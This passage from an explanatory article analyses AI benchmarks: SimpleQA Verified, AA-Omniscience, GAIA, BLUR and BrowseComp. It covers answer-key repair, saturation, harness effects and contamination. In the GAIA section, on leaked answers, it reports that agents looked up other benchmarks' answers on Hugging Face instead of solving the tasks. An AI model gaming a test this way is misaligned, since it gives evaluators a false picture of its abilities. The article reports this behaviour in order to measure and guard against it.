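| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all three test models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

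Repairing the answer key raised the score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4, so part of SimpleQA's apparent difficulty came from unfair marking. For example, the original key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, and the grader rejected 8,333. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. It allows a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but small counts must still be exact.

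In the last step, the team discarded 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. They did this to lower the score again and leave developers as much room for improvement as before. The change makes the benchmark look harder but adds no evidence about which of the three models is better.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grading of hedged responses. To find unclear cases, they had the judge grade the same responses ten times at a setting that made its verdicts more random, then read those whose grades varied most. Under the original rules, a response that wavered between two names counted as incorrect. Under the new instructions, it counts as not attempted unless it settles on one name, in which case the judge grades only that name.

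Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F-score of 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3 and o3 with 51.9. Using 1,000 questions instead of 4,326 roughly doubles the standard error, so the gap between two models must also be about twice as large before a reader can trust their order. In plain accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 4.4 points, which is borderline statistically reliable if one compares only the totals.

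The top scores have since moved closer to 100%. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself, and the best score listed in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* is 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 74%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 48% for an xAI model from July 2026. The benchmark still separates these models easily. Models near the top are much harder to separate, because two models scoring around 94% would have to differ by about two points to be told apart by their totals alone, and only six points remain above 94% even with a perfect answer key.

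Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, not the F-score, but the two are equal for a model that attempts every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions in 2025, so the rise from about 55% to 94% is mostly real and not a product of the different measures. But the prompts also differ. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that in August 2026 the group began adding an instruction that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so comparing their accuracy partly measured their willingness to guess. With the instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

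Contamination may also inflate very high closed-book scores, and Epoch AI suspects it in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. But closed-book scores can also rise without any new facts entering a model. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university, which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of those facts. If the same holds for SimpleQA's facts, a closed-book score depends as much on how well a model recalls facts as on how many it has stored.

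### AA-Omniscience: knowing when not to answer

Epoch AI's instruction gives a cleaner measure of knowledge, but it removes the information in the third grade. A person who relies on a model without search also needs to know how often it will invent an answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and how often models invent answers. Like SimpleQA, it consists of questions with short factual answers, and models must respond without tools. The questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering.

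Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it applies the one-point penalty from the launch table above. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

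hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 46, which means that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it answered incorrectly, was therefore roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on fewer than 5% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered more questions correctly, but it gave almost five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

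A difference of this size is rare among leading models. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* observed that the leaders were nearly tied on most of an earlier set of Artificial Analysis tests, and named hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience as one of the few exceptions. Single-fact questions can therefore still separate the best models, as long as the score accounts for wrong answers.

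However, the hallucination rate understates how often a model guesses, because lucky guesses count as correct. It also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, while one that knew 99% of the answers but guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%.

Since the benchmark's launch, models that know more have not always been better at withholding wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis (2025), Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 28%. Developers can reduce this rate without making a model less accurate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no loss of accuracy. Both of these rates come from the original set of questions,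 so they are not directly comparable with those in Artificial Analysis (2025).

That original set of 6,000 questions lasted less than a year. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced it with a set of 3,000, removing the saturated questions and the 600 it had published, correcting others and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone. The firm again published some questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the two parts differed by 0.2 points. Since the published questions were new, this shows mainly that the two parts are equally hard. If models later do better on the public part, that will suggest its questions have reached their training data.

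## Adding steps and tools: GAIA

SimpleQA became easy once models could search, because most of its questions need only one page. GAIA's questions usually require a solver to combine several pages or files. Mialon and colleagues built it in 2023 from tasks that people find simple in concept but tedious to carry out. Other benchmark builders were writing ever harder exam questions at the time, although models already did well on law and medical exams that most people would fail. GAIA's tasks test whether a system can complete a long sequence of actions without a mistake, and their short answers are easy to check.

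The team told its question writers to combine sources and to make sure the answer did not exist in plain text on the internet, so that a model could not have memorized it. The questions follow the plain-text rule only loosely. One asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, and the writer read the answer, 90, from the trial's page on a US government website. A solver still had to find the right trial and the right field.

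### Three levels of difficulty

GAIA sorts its 466 questions into three levels, based mainly on how many steps and tools the question writers needed to answer them. The tools include web browsers, spreadsheet readers and programs that run code.

| Level | Questions | Typical requirement | People's score | People's average time | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and five steps | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
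| 2 | 245 | Five to ten steps and several tools | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |

Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Both figures are somewhat high because the researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question and calculated the human score only on questions that had passed validation. Pasting a question into a search engine and reading the first page of results solved 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none at higher levels, so a single search was rarely enough.

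The number of steps is a rough measure of difficulty. The clinical trial question is in Level 1, although its writer took eight steps. Another question, found in a copy of the public data on Hugging Face, asks how many Twitter posts are cited on the Wikipedia pages for each day of August. Its writer recorded seven steps, but one of them was to repeat the process for every day of the month, which is tedious for a person but easy for a short program.

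Longer questions were also harder to write well. Only 47% of the draft Level 3 questions passed validation as written, compared with 75% at Level 1.

### The astronaut question, step by step

The NASA question described earlier takes at least seven steps: open the picture, identify the smaller astronaut, find his group, list its members, look up their flight times, pick the lowest total above zero, and write it in minutes in the requested form. Looking up the flight times takes a separate search for each member, unless one page lists them all. White's total of 5,876 minutes is 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, so a source that rounds to whole days is not precise enough. If a member of the group never flew, a solver who forgot to exclude him would wrongly pick him, with zero minutes. Some mistakes would not affect the answer, such as identifying the wrong astronaut from the same group, or misreading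 the total of someone who spent months in space, as long as the misread total stays above White's.

At the last step, a system could lose the point even with a correct answer in the requested format. NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)* notes that GAIA's scoring program reads a reference answer such as "3,676" as a list of two items. By the same logic, it would read "White; 5,876", the form the question asks for, as three items and mark it wrong because the reference answer, "White; 5876", has two.

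### From 15% to above 90%

GAIA scores come from two sets of questions, which readers should keep apart. Anyone can download the answers to 165 of the questions, known as the public or validation set. The answers to the other 301 are hidden, and developers submit their systems' responses to an official leaderboard for scoring. The two sets have almost the same mix of levels.

Many papers report only the public set. *Agent KB* (2025) gives two reasons: most earlier work used it, which makes comparison easier, and the paper's own method needs the correct answers while it runs.

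| Date | Questions | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | All 466 | GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 15% |
| June 2024 | Hidden set | Hugging Face Agents with GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| 2025 | Public set | Claude Opus 4 in a standard harness | 64.8% |
| Spring 2026 | Public set | Leni, a commercial agent | 75.2% |
| By June 2026 | Public set | Best of 15 agents in a Princeton comparison | 79.2% |
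| June 2026 | Hidden set | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v44 | 93.4% |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the project behind the 2025 result, an effort to test agents under common conditions. The project's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, shows how much the harness matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning effort scored 64.2% in one harness and 35.8% in another. The higher-scoring run came within one question of Claude Opus 4's winning score and cost $122, compared with $666 for the Opus 4 run. The Princeton site's later reliability comparison, *Benchmark: GAIA*, lists the 79.2% result.

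The hidden-set record is much higher. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) reports that the company's system answered 281 of the 301 questions correctly. The fifth-place system as of July 2026 answered 277 correctly, according to Walker's *GAIA (General AI Assistants)*. The top five systems were within four questions of each other and all close to 100%, so GAIA's hidden set fits the description of a saturated benchmark.

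Systems score higher on the questions whose answers are secret, probably because teams obtain those scores differently. The Princeton researchers ran general-purpose agents, while companies tune their entries for the official leaderboard, often combine several models, and can submit many versions. CustomGPT.ai held both first and fifth place with different versions of its system. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* also states that it lists only the best run for the GAIA team's own submissions, and that the public-set leaderboard was closed because it was "no longer informative".

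### Why difficulty made of steps fades fast

Suppose a question takes n steps, and the solver gets each one right independently with probability p. If every step must be right, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

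A system that gets 90% of steps right answers only 35% of ten-step questions correctly, which makes the benchmark look very hard. If the system gets 99% of steps right, its score rises to 90%. To bring the score back down to 35%, the builders would need questions with about 105 steps, which few people would want to write or check.

GAIA's scores fit this pattern. If a typical Level 2 question takes eight steps, GPT-4's 9.7% on that level in 2023 corresponds to about 75% success per step, and the hidden-set leader's 91.8% in 2026 corresponds to about 99%. An improvement that sounds moderate for a single step would therefore be enough to take the benchmark from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

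Multi-step questions also separate systems less well as the systems improve. Halving the error rate per step from 10% to 5% raises the score on ten-step questions by 25 points, but halving it from 1% to 0.5% raises the score by only about 5.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, but systems tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Suppose a system succeeds on 100% of the steps in half the questions and 80% of the steps in the other half. Its average success rate per step is 90%, but its score on ten-step questions is about 55%, above the 35% the formula predicts. Such a system could quickly reach a respectable score and then improve slowly, because all its failures are in the second half of the questions.

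Some of those failures have little to do with reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared several harnesses and recorded why attempts did not finish. A model provider's content filter stopped 28 attempts, all on the same two questions. Nine attempts exceeded a provider's limit of 100 pages per PDF, and 39 produced prompts that were too long, mostly on a small set of questions. Rerunning the same setup would probably not fix these failures.

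Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to allow for this. Let c be the chance that a checker catches an error, r the chance that the agent then fixes it, f the chance that the checker flags a correct step by mistake, and b the chance that the resulting "correction" breaks that step. The success rate per step becomes

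p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term covers correct steps that survive checking, and the second covers errors that the agent fixes. Checking helps only if these fixes outweigh the damage from false alarms. In a test on spreadsheet tasks, the checker in Leni, the system that Dastidar's company sells, caught 8 of 40 errors, of which 6 were repaired, and raised no false alarms. If the same rates applied to single steps, checking would raise the success rate per step from 90% to 91.5%, and the rate over ten steps from 35% to 41%. On GAIA, Leni changed its plan on about 38% of questions, mostly after a source failed. Dastidar could not cleanly measure how much this helped, and most of the system's gain over a bare model came from other parts of the harness.

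*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used 117 recorded GAIA runs in which experts had marked the errors. The experts found 570 errors, almost five per run, and rated 120 as low-impact and 270 as high-impact. Not every error needs repair, so a model in which any single error ruins the answer is too pessimistic for these agents.

Shortcuts can remove steps from a question. One GAIA question asks for the city where the Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov in Nedoshivina's 2010 paper ended up. The intended solution is to find the paper, use it to identify a museum, and then find the museum's city. Mialon and colleagues show GPT-4 solving it with one search, because the title of a catalogue in the results included "Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg". Such a question is no harder than a SimpleQA question for a system with a good search engine.

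### Defective questions and leaked answers

Longer chains also make the answer key less reliable. If a question relies on five web pages and each has a 97% chance of staying usable, the question has an 86% chance of staying usable. Mialon and colleagues expected some decay and suggested replacing broken questions every year. By 2025, users on the dataset's Hugging Face page were disputing several of the public answers.

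In the most complete audit, *GAIA-Verified*, the Hugging Face user anivenu (2026) judged 27 of the 165 public questions (16.4%) defective. In most cases, a source had changed or vanished, or a literal reading of the question led to a different answer. Plain mistakes by the question writers were less common. Two reference answers included an article such as "the", which GAIA's own instructions forbid, so a system that followed them could not match those answers. The audit removed 18 of the 27 questions and corrected the answers to the other 9.

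These defects could explain much of the gap on the public set, but not all. Leni missed 41 questions, so the 27 defective ones account for at most two-thirds of its failures. The agent that scored 79.2% missed about 34, so the limit for it is about four-fifths. The true shares are probably lower, because a system can still match a defective answer by finding an old version of a page or guessing what the writer meant.

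The audit does not cover the hidden set. If 16.4% of its questions were also defective, that would be about 49 questions, yet the leading system missed only 20. Either the hidden set has fewer defects, or the leader's answers match the answer key on many defective questions. Without an audit, no one can tell how many of the 20 missed questions a better system could score on.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. NEAR AI warns that the public data includes the writers' full solutions as well as the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up other benchmarks on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. To check for this on GAIA, Dastidar searched the records of 803 Leni runs for the addresses of pages known to contain GAIA material. These addresses appeared in 25 runs, nearly always in search results rather than as pages the agent opened. Seven of those runs counted toward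 the 75.2% score, and all seven were correct. Treating them as failures lowers the score to 70.9%, so this kind of leak explains at most about four points. The search does not rule out that the models had learned some answers in training.

Old questions are hard to replace without a lot of work. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) had a language model write 378 variations on the public questions, ran an agent three times on each, and took the majority answer as the reference. The paper does not treat those answers as reliable.

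### BLUR: easy for people in a different way

A task can be simple for people without being a long chain of known steps. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced BLUR, a set of 573 questions about things someone half remembers. One asks for a 2017 book with a snowman on the cover, written by a co-author of *Conversaciones para Triunfar*. The answer is *Hho the Snowman: The Great Journey*. A quarter of the questions come with a file, such as a photograph or a sound clip.

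In a harder example, someone remembers visiting a bank in Ibadan, Nigeria, and has a photograph of the building opposite. A person found the bank in just under 16 minutes by matching the photograph to a video, identifying a bus terminal, and looking around in Google Street View. ChatGPT searched for banks and chose the wrong one. The solver has to try and reject possibilities, so the number of steps is not known in advance.

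People scored 98%, while the best system at the time, a Hugging Face agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 56%. The best model without tools scored 49%, so tools added only seven points. Some agents stopped at the first candidate that fit part of the description, and others kept returning to a website that would not load.

The 98% human score is slightly inflated by how the questions were selected. After one person wrote a question, a second person tried to answer it. If their answers differed, the team kept the question only if the second person accepted the writer's answer and could explain the mistake. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the score therefore does not describe how well people do on half-remembered things in general. The system scores date from early 2025, before the large gains on GAIA, so they are a poor guide to how current agents would do.

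BLUR also shows that how long a question takes people is a weak guide to how hard it is for an agent. The best system scored 60% on questions that took people under ten minutes and 54% on those that took over twenty. *ARE* (2025) describes Gaia2, a successor to GAIA that places agents in a simulated mobile environment. Because of this kind of mismatch between human effort and difficulty for agents, its designers test each task's difficulty on agents instead of inferring it from human effort. *Gaia2* (2026) adds that each task is meant to test one ability, such as adapting to changes or acting at the right moment, so that a low score identifies a particular weakness.

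## Questions written backwards from the answer: BrowseComp and its variants

GAIA's questions are long, but a solver can usually see where to begin. An inverted question removes that starting point. The writer picks an answer first, then describes it using facts that are also true of many other things, so that the answer is hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI used this method for BrowseComp, released in April 2025, when search had already made SimpleQA easy. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reported that an agent might have to search tens or hundreds of websites to find an answer.

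### Starting from the answer

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* describes how OpenAI's writers made BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. A writer chose a person, place or thing, picked a set of properties that only it had in combination, and asked what had them all. In one question, the solver has to name a short-lived television series from the 1990s, given that one of its actors was born in Tennessee, another immigrated from the Caribbean, and the father of a third worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years.

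Typing these clues into a search engine is unlikely to help. Many actors come from Tennessee, and a page that mentions a father's police career is probably a biography that says little about the series. SimpleQA's question about *To Serve and Protect* could include the show's name because it asked for a detail about the show, but here the name is what has to be found.

The writers also had to show that each question was difficult. They confirmed that another person could not answer it within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, also had to fail, as did an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's product for long web investigations.

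Both checks depend on how much effort the solver makes. Ten minutes is short for this kind of search, and LiveBrowseComp's annotators, who spent much longer, solved about 30% of the questions they tried. The checks on models had a similar weakness, since one system with specialized methods and a lot of computation per question answered about half of the questions correctly in OpenAI's first tests.

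### Why finding takes longer than checking

Suppose a question has a million possible answers and five clues that each fit 5% of them. One clue leaves 50,000 candidates. If the clues are independent, two leave 2,500, three leave 125 and four leave about 6. All five leave the true answer and, on average, 0.3 others. In general, with N candidates and c independent clues that each fit a share q of them, about Nq^c wrong candidates remain.

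Testing a name takes only five look-ups, one for each clue, but someone who doesn't have a name to start with may have to test thousands. The number of look-ups depends on how many clues the solver can apply at once. If a web page lists the 125 candidates that fit three of the clues, the solver can look up the fourth clue for each of them and the fifth for the six or so that remain, which takes about 131 look-ups at most. At two minutes each, this would take a person more than four hours, but an agent with a limit of 250 steps, like the one in LiveBrowseComp's harness, could finish the list.

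The same arithmetic shows that the answer in the key may not be the only correct one. If an average of 0.3 other candidates fit every clue, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The writer knows that the intended answer fits, but proving that nothing else does would require the full search that the question was designed to make impractical. A sixth clue of the same strength would reduce the risk to under 2%. Real clues also overlap, so a clue may rule out fewer candidates than its writer expects. For example, actors born in Tennessee are more likely than most people to have worked on American television.

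### From under 10% to above 90%

Most of the systems in OpenAI's first tests scored below 10%. In 2025, the academic paper *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* tested an open-source agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on 60 BrowseComp questions, and none of the three answered any correctly.

Scores then rose steeply. R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures in the table below from Anthropic's system cards (technical reports it publishes with its models) and OpenAI's launch material. The last three rows are from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

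| Date | System | BrowseComp score | With several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most systems in OpenAI's first tests | Under 10% | |
| April 2025 | Best system in OpenAI's first tests | About 50% | |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | |
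| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the agentic search score in the July launch table that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reproduced. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, which collects scores secondhand, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at 68.9% in November 2025. Developers' own scores are also higher than those from a common harness, where the best model in LiveBrowseComp reached 77.3%.

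OpenAI still included BrowseComp among the tests of professional work in its September 2026 launch table, but the scores barely separated the leading models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.1 points of each other, or about 14 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5, at 87.4%, was far enough behind that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although a different harness could. The entry for Claude Fable 5.1 is blank.

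BrowseComp had also become a poor measure of progress between model generations. Its score rose by 1.1 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while in the same table the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%.

### Longer searches and crowded contexts

A comparison of two simple agents shows why early systems did so badly. Open Deep Research, the open-source agent that scored zero, turned each question into one search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. For an inverted question, the top result is unlikely to contain more than one or two of the clues. The researchers then built a version that extracted the clues, split the question into smaller ones, searched for each, and added new ones as it learned more. It answered 6 of the 60 test questions and 12 of a separate 60 used during development, but these samples are too small to show whether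 tuning on the development questions explains the difference.

During a long search, every page an agent reads stays in its context (the text the model takes in before each new step), and the useful sentences soon become a small part of it. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that kept the five most recent sets of search results and pages and replaced older ones with a short placeholder. The agent's own reasoning stayed in place, and it could reopen any page it had seen. Search results and pages had made up more than 85% of the context by the end of a typical run, so replacing the older ones left much more room for further searching.

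Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that Chen, Ma and colleagues built around a fixed collection of documents. These are some of the results with the best of three search tools.

| Model | Full context | Old results removed | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% | 58.9% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 54 |
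| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5% | 76.2% | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5% | 84.3% | 58 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48 |

Removing old results helped models with middling scores most. Of the three models that already scored around 80%, only DeepSeek's gained noticeably, although all three made dozens of extra tool calls per question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models have learned to ignore old results, so removing them helps little and sometimes deletes evidence the models need. Trimming the context can therefore explain part of the rise from 50% to 75%, but probably less of the rise from 80% to 90%.

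A better search tool made a larger difference. With its full context, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 45.5% using an older keyword-matching method and 72.5% using a tool trained for search agents. Context management can't help if the right page never appears in the results.

An agent can also restart with an empty context, carrying over only the question and a summary of what it has tried, but the summary may omit something important. OpenAI says that in long coding sessions, repeated summaries can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. A search agent could similarly forget which candidates it had already ruled out. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search the earlier text rather than rely on repeated summaries.

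### Easy checking also helps the agent

Builders like inverted questions partly because they are simple to grade. An agent can also check its own answers against the clues, even without the reference answer. If its candidate is a television series, for example, it can look up the cast and reject the series if none of the actors came from the Caribbean. By contrast, an agent that answers "White; 5876" to GAIA's astronaut question can check that answer only by redoing much of the work.

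With a reliable check, more attempts lead to more correct answers. If each attempt finds the answer 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8), and the check will identify the correct answer. Without a check, an agent that picked one of its eight answers at random would be right only 30% of the time.

Even occasional errors in the check can noticeably reduce the gain from repeated attempts. An imperfect check might always accept the right answer but also accept one wrong answer in ten, perhaps because a page is ambiguous or because the wrong candidate fits all the clues. If the agent stops at the first answer that passes, its success rate over eight attempts then drops from 94% to 79%.

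A larger problem is that attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. An average of 30% could mean that the agent has a 60% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. With eight attempts per question, it would then answer about 50% of the questions correctly at least once, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Published scores suggest that real agents are closer to this second case. Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on BrowseComp-EN (test)* reports that an agent called LThinker++ answered 18.1% of questions correctly in one attempt and 31.5% at least once in three attempts. If the attempts were independent and every question had the same odds of success, the three-attempt score would have been 45%. A simpler agent on the same page went from 16.0% to 27.3%, where the same calculation gives 41%. These figures are secondhand and come from weak agents,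 but the shortfall is large.

LThinker++'s two scores would fit a benchmark on which the agent had about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly for 36% of the questions and no chance on the rest. Eight attempts per question would then reach only 36%, while the formula that assumes equal odds on every question predicts 80%. Other patterns could produce the same two scores, so this only illustrates how quickly repeated attempts might stop helping.

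Teams of agents show a similar limit at the top of the scale. In the June figures, using several agents together raised Claude Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.3% to 88.5%. Mythos 5 would have reached 98.6% with two independent attempts at each question and a perfect way to pick out a correct answer. The comparison is rough because agents in a team may divide up a question instead of each attempting all of it. Still, most of the questions that Mythos 5 missed alone were apparently also hard for the team or had faulty reference answers.

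Having agents work as a team raised BrowseComp scores enough to affect rankings. A team of Opus 4.8 agents scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on its own, although Mythos 5 was clearly the stronger model on other tests in the same table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports single-agent and multi-agent BrowseComp in separate sections. OpenAI's launch table reports each model's best score at any effort setting. To judge which model searches better, readers need to know how much searching each one did.

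### Training on questions of the same kind

Inverted questions are also easy to generate automatically. A program can start from a web page about an obscure subject, follow links to collect related facts, replace exact details with vague ones ("1987" becomes "the late 1980s"), and ask for the original subject. Because the program starts with the answer, no person has to solve the question. EvoBrowseComp's agent-written questions suggest that such questions can be good enough for testing, and those used for training can be of lower quality.

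The short answers make the training simple to automate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a program compares each answer with the known one, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. On these questions, that could include trying the rarest clue first, or giving up on a candidate as soon as one clue fails.

*BrowseComp-V3* (2026) cites several 2025 projects that trained search agents through reinforcement learning or by having them imitate recorded searches. One of them, WebShaper, uses agents to generate the training data.

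It is hard to say how much of the rise in scores came from this practice. In Zhang and colleagues' common harness, Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model specialized for search, scored 80.7% with a full context. Two general-purpose Qwen models of about the same size scored 62.9% and, for the newer one, 72.5%. But OpenResearcher, another specialized model of that size, scored only 68.6%, less than the newer Qwen. The models also differ in much besides their search training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

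If such training works, a benchmark can become easy for models even if none of its questions leak. BrowseComp's questions all have a similar structure, so a model that has practiced on thousands of imitations will have learned habits that help with all of them. Its score will then reflect that practice as well as any general research skill. Private questions written in the same way would not prevent this.

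### BrowseComp-ZH: the same method in Chinese

*BrowseComp-ZH* renewed BrowseComp in a simple way in 2025, by applying its method to the Chinese-language web. Each of its 289 questions was written backwards from a factual answer, and the set went through two stages of quality control. The questions cover 11 fields, including film, art, history and medicine.

In the first tests, most models scored below 10%, including GPT-4o at 6.2%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, at 42.9%. Wizwand lists its score on the original benchmark as 51.5%. The difference is probably not just chance, but it may not be due to the language either, because different people wrote the two sets of questions.

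The advantage did not last long. In the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max scored 73.4%, about 30 points above the first record. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, reached 31.8% with old results removed from its context. The study covered only models with downloadable weights, so other systems may have scored higher.

These results suggest that the Chinese web made the task harder but did not require a different skill. An agent that has learned to combine clues and discard candidates can do the same in another language, provided that the model reads that language well and the search tool covers websites written in it. BrowseComp-ZH is also less precise than the original because it has fewer than a quarter as many questions. When two systems score near 73%, their totals must differ by about seven points to show reliably, without other evidence, which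 system is better.

### BrowseComp-V3: adding images

BrowseComp-V3, released in February 2026, changes the task more than BrowseComp-ZH did. It has 300 questions with 383 images, and the evidence for an answer is spread across text and pictures on several web pages. An agent may have to crop a photograph, search the web for matching images, and compare the results with another picture. The builders required all the evidence to be publicly searchable, because some earlier image benchmarks had relied on videos or documents that agents could not find.

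Despite the name, these questions have more in common with GAIA's chains of steps than with inverted questions in the strict sense. Annotators explored the web with search and image tools, recorded the route to each answer, and divided it into sub-goals. After other people checked the routes, the team used leading models to filter out questions that were too easy.

People with PhD-level expertise solved 68% of the questions, with up to 30 minutes for each. The best AI system, GPT-5.2-Thinking on OpenAI's website, solved 39.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 36.0% in the study's own harness and 6.0% without tools. By then, the leading models scored far higher than people on the original BrowseComp, where annotators with more time had solved about 30%. The two studies used different people and conditions, but images seem to have made the task harder only for models.

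GPT-5.2-Thinking completed 66% of the sub-goals, so it often made substantial progress on questions that it failed. Across four models, most errors came from misreading an image or failing to find the relevant part of it. The stronger commercial models made fewer of these errors, and their main difficulty was planning a long search.

That second finding makes it doubtful that the difficulty will last. If models learn to read images reliably, the remaining difficulty will mostly be long searching, which developers have already improved on the original benchmark. The harness in *BrowseComp-V3* also allowed only 20 rounds of interaction per question, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 500. In the researchers' own tests, raising the limit improved scores substantially, especially for the larger of two Qwen models. Making more attempts and selecting the best answer also kept raising the larger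 model's score. The limit on steps may therefore explain part of the gap between 36% and the human score.

The launch scores cannot settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since, but they do show that adding images lowered scores more than changing the language did. Deep Research scored 42.9% when BrowseComp-ZH launched. Almost a year later, GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 39.1% at the launch of the benchmark with images, even though search agents had improved greatly in the meantime.

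## Correct answers that did not come from searching

An agent can get a search question right without finding the answer by searching. For example, on BrowseComp's question about a short-lived 1990s television series, a model may recognize the series from the clues because it read about the show and its cast on ordinary web pages during training. Its training text may also have included a copy of BrowseComp with the answer next to the question, or the agent may come across such a copy online during the test. Any of these raises the score without any improvement in searching.

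Broad knowledge is a real ability, and the only mistake is to count answers that come from it as evidence of search skill. Someone who asks an assistant about a television series benefits if the model already knows the series. A memorized or copied benchmark answer, however, is useless outside the benchmark. Researchers call both cases contamination and can remove some of it by blocking websites or cleaning training data, though neither measure removes the model's general knowledge.

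### What models answer with no tools

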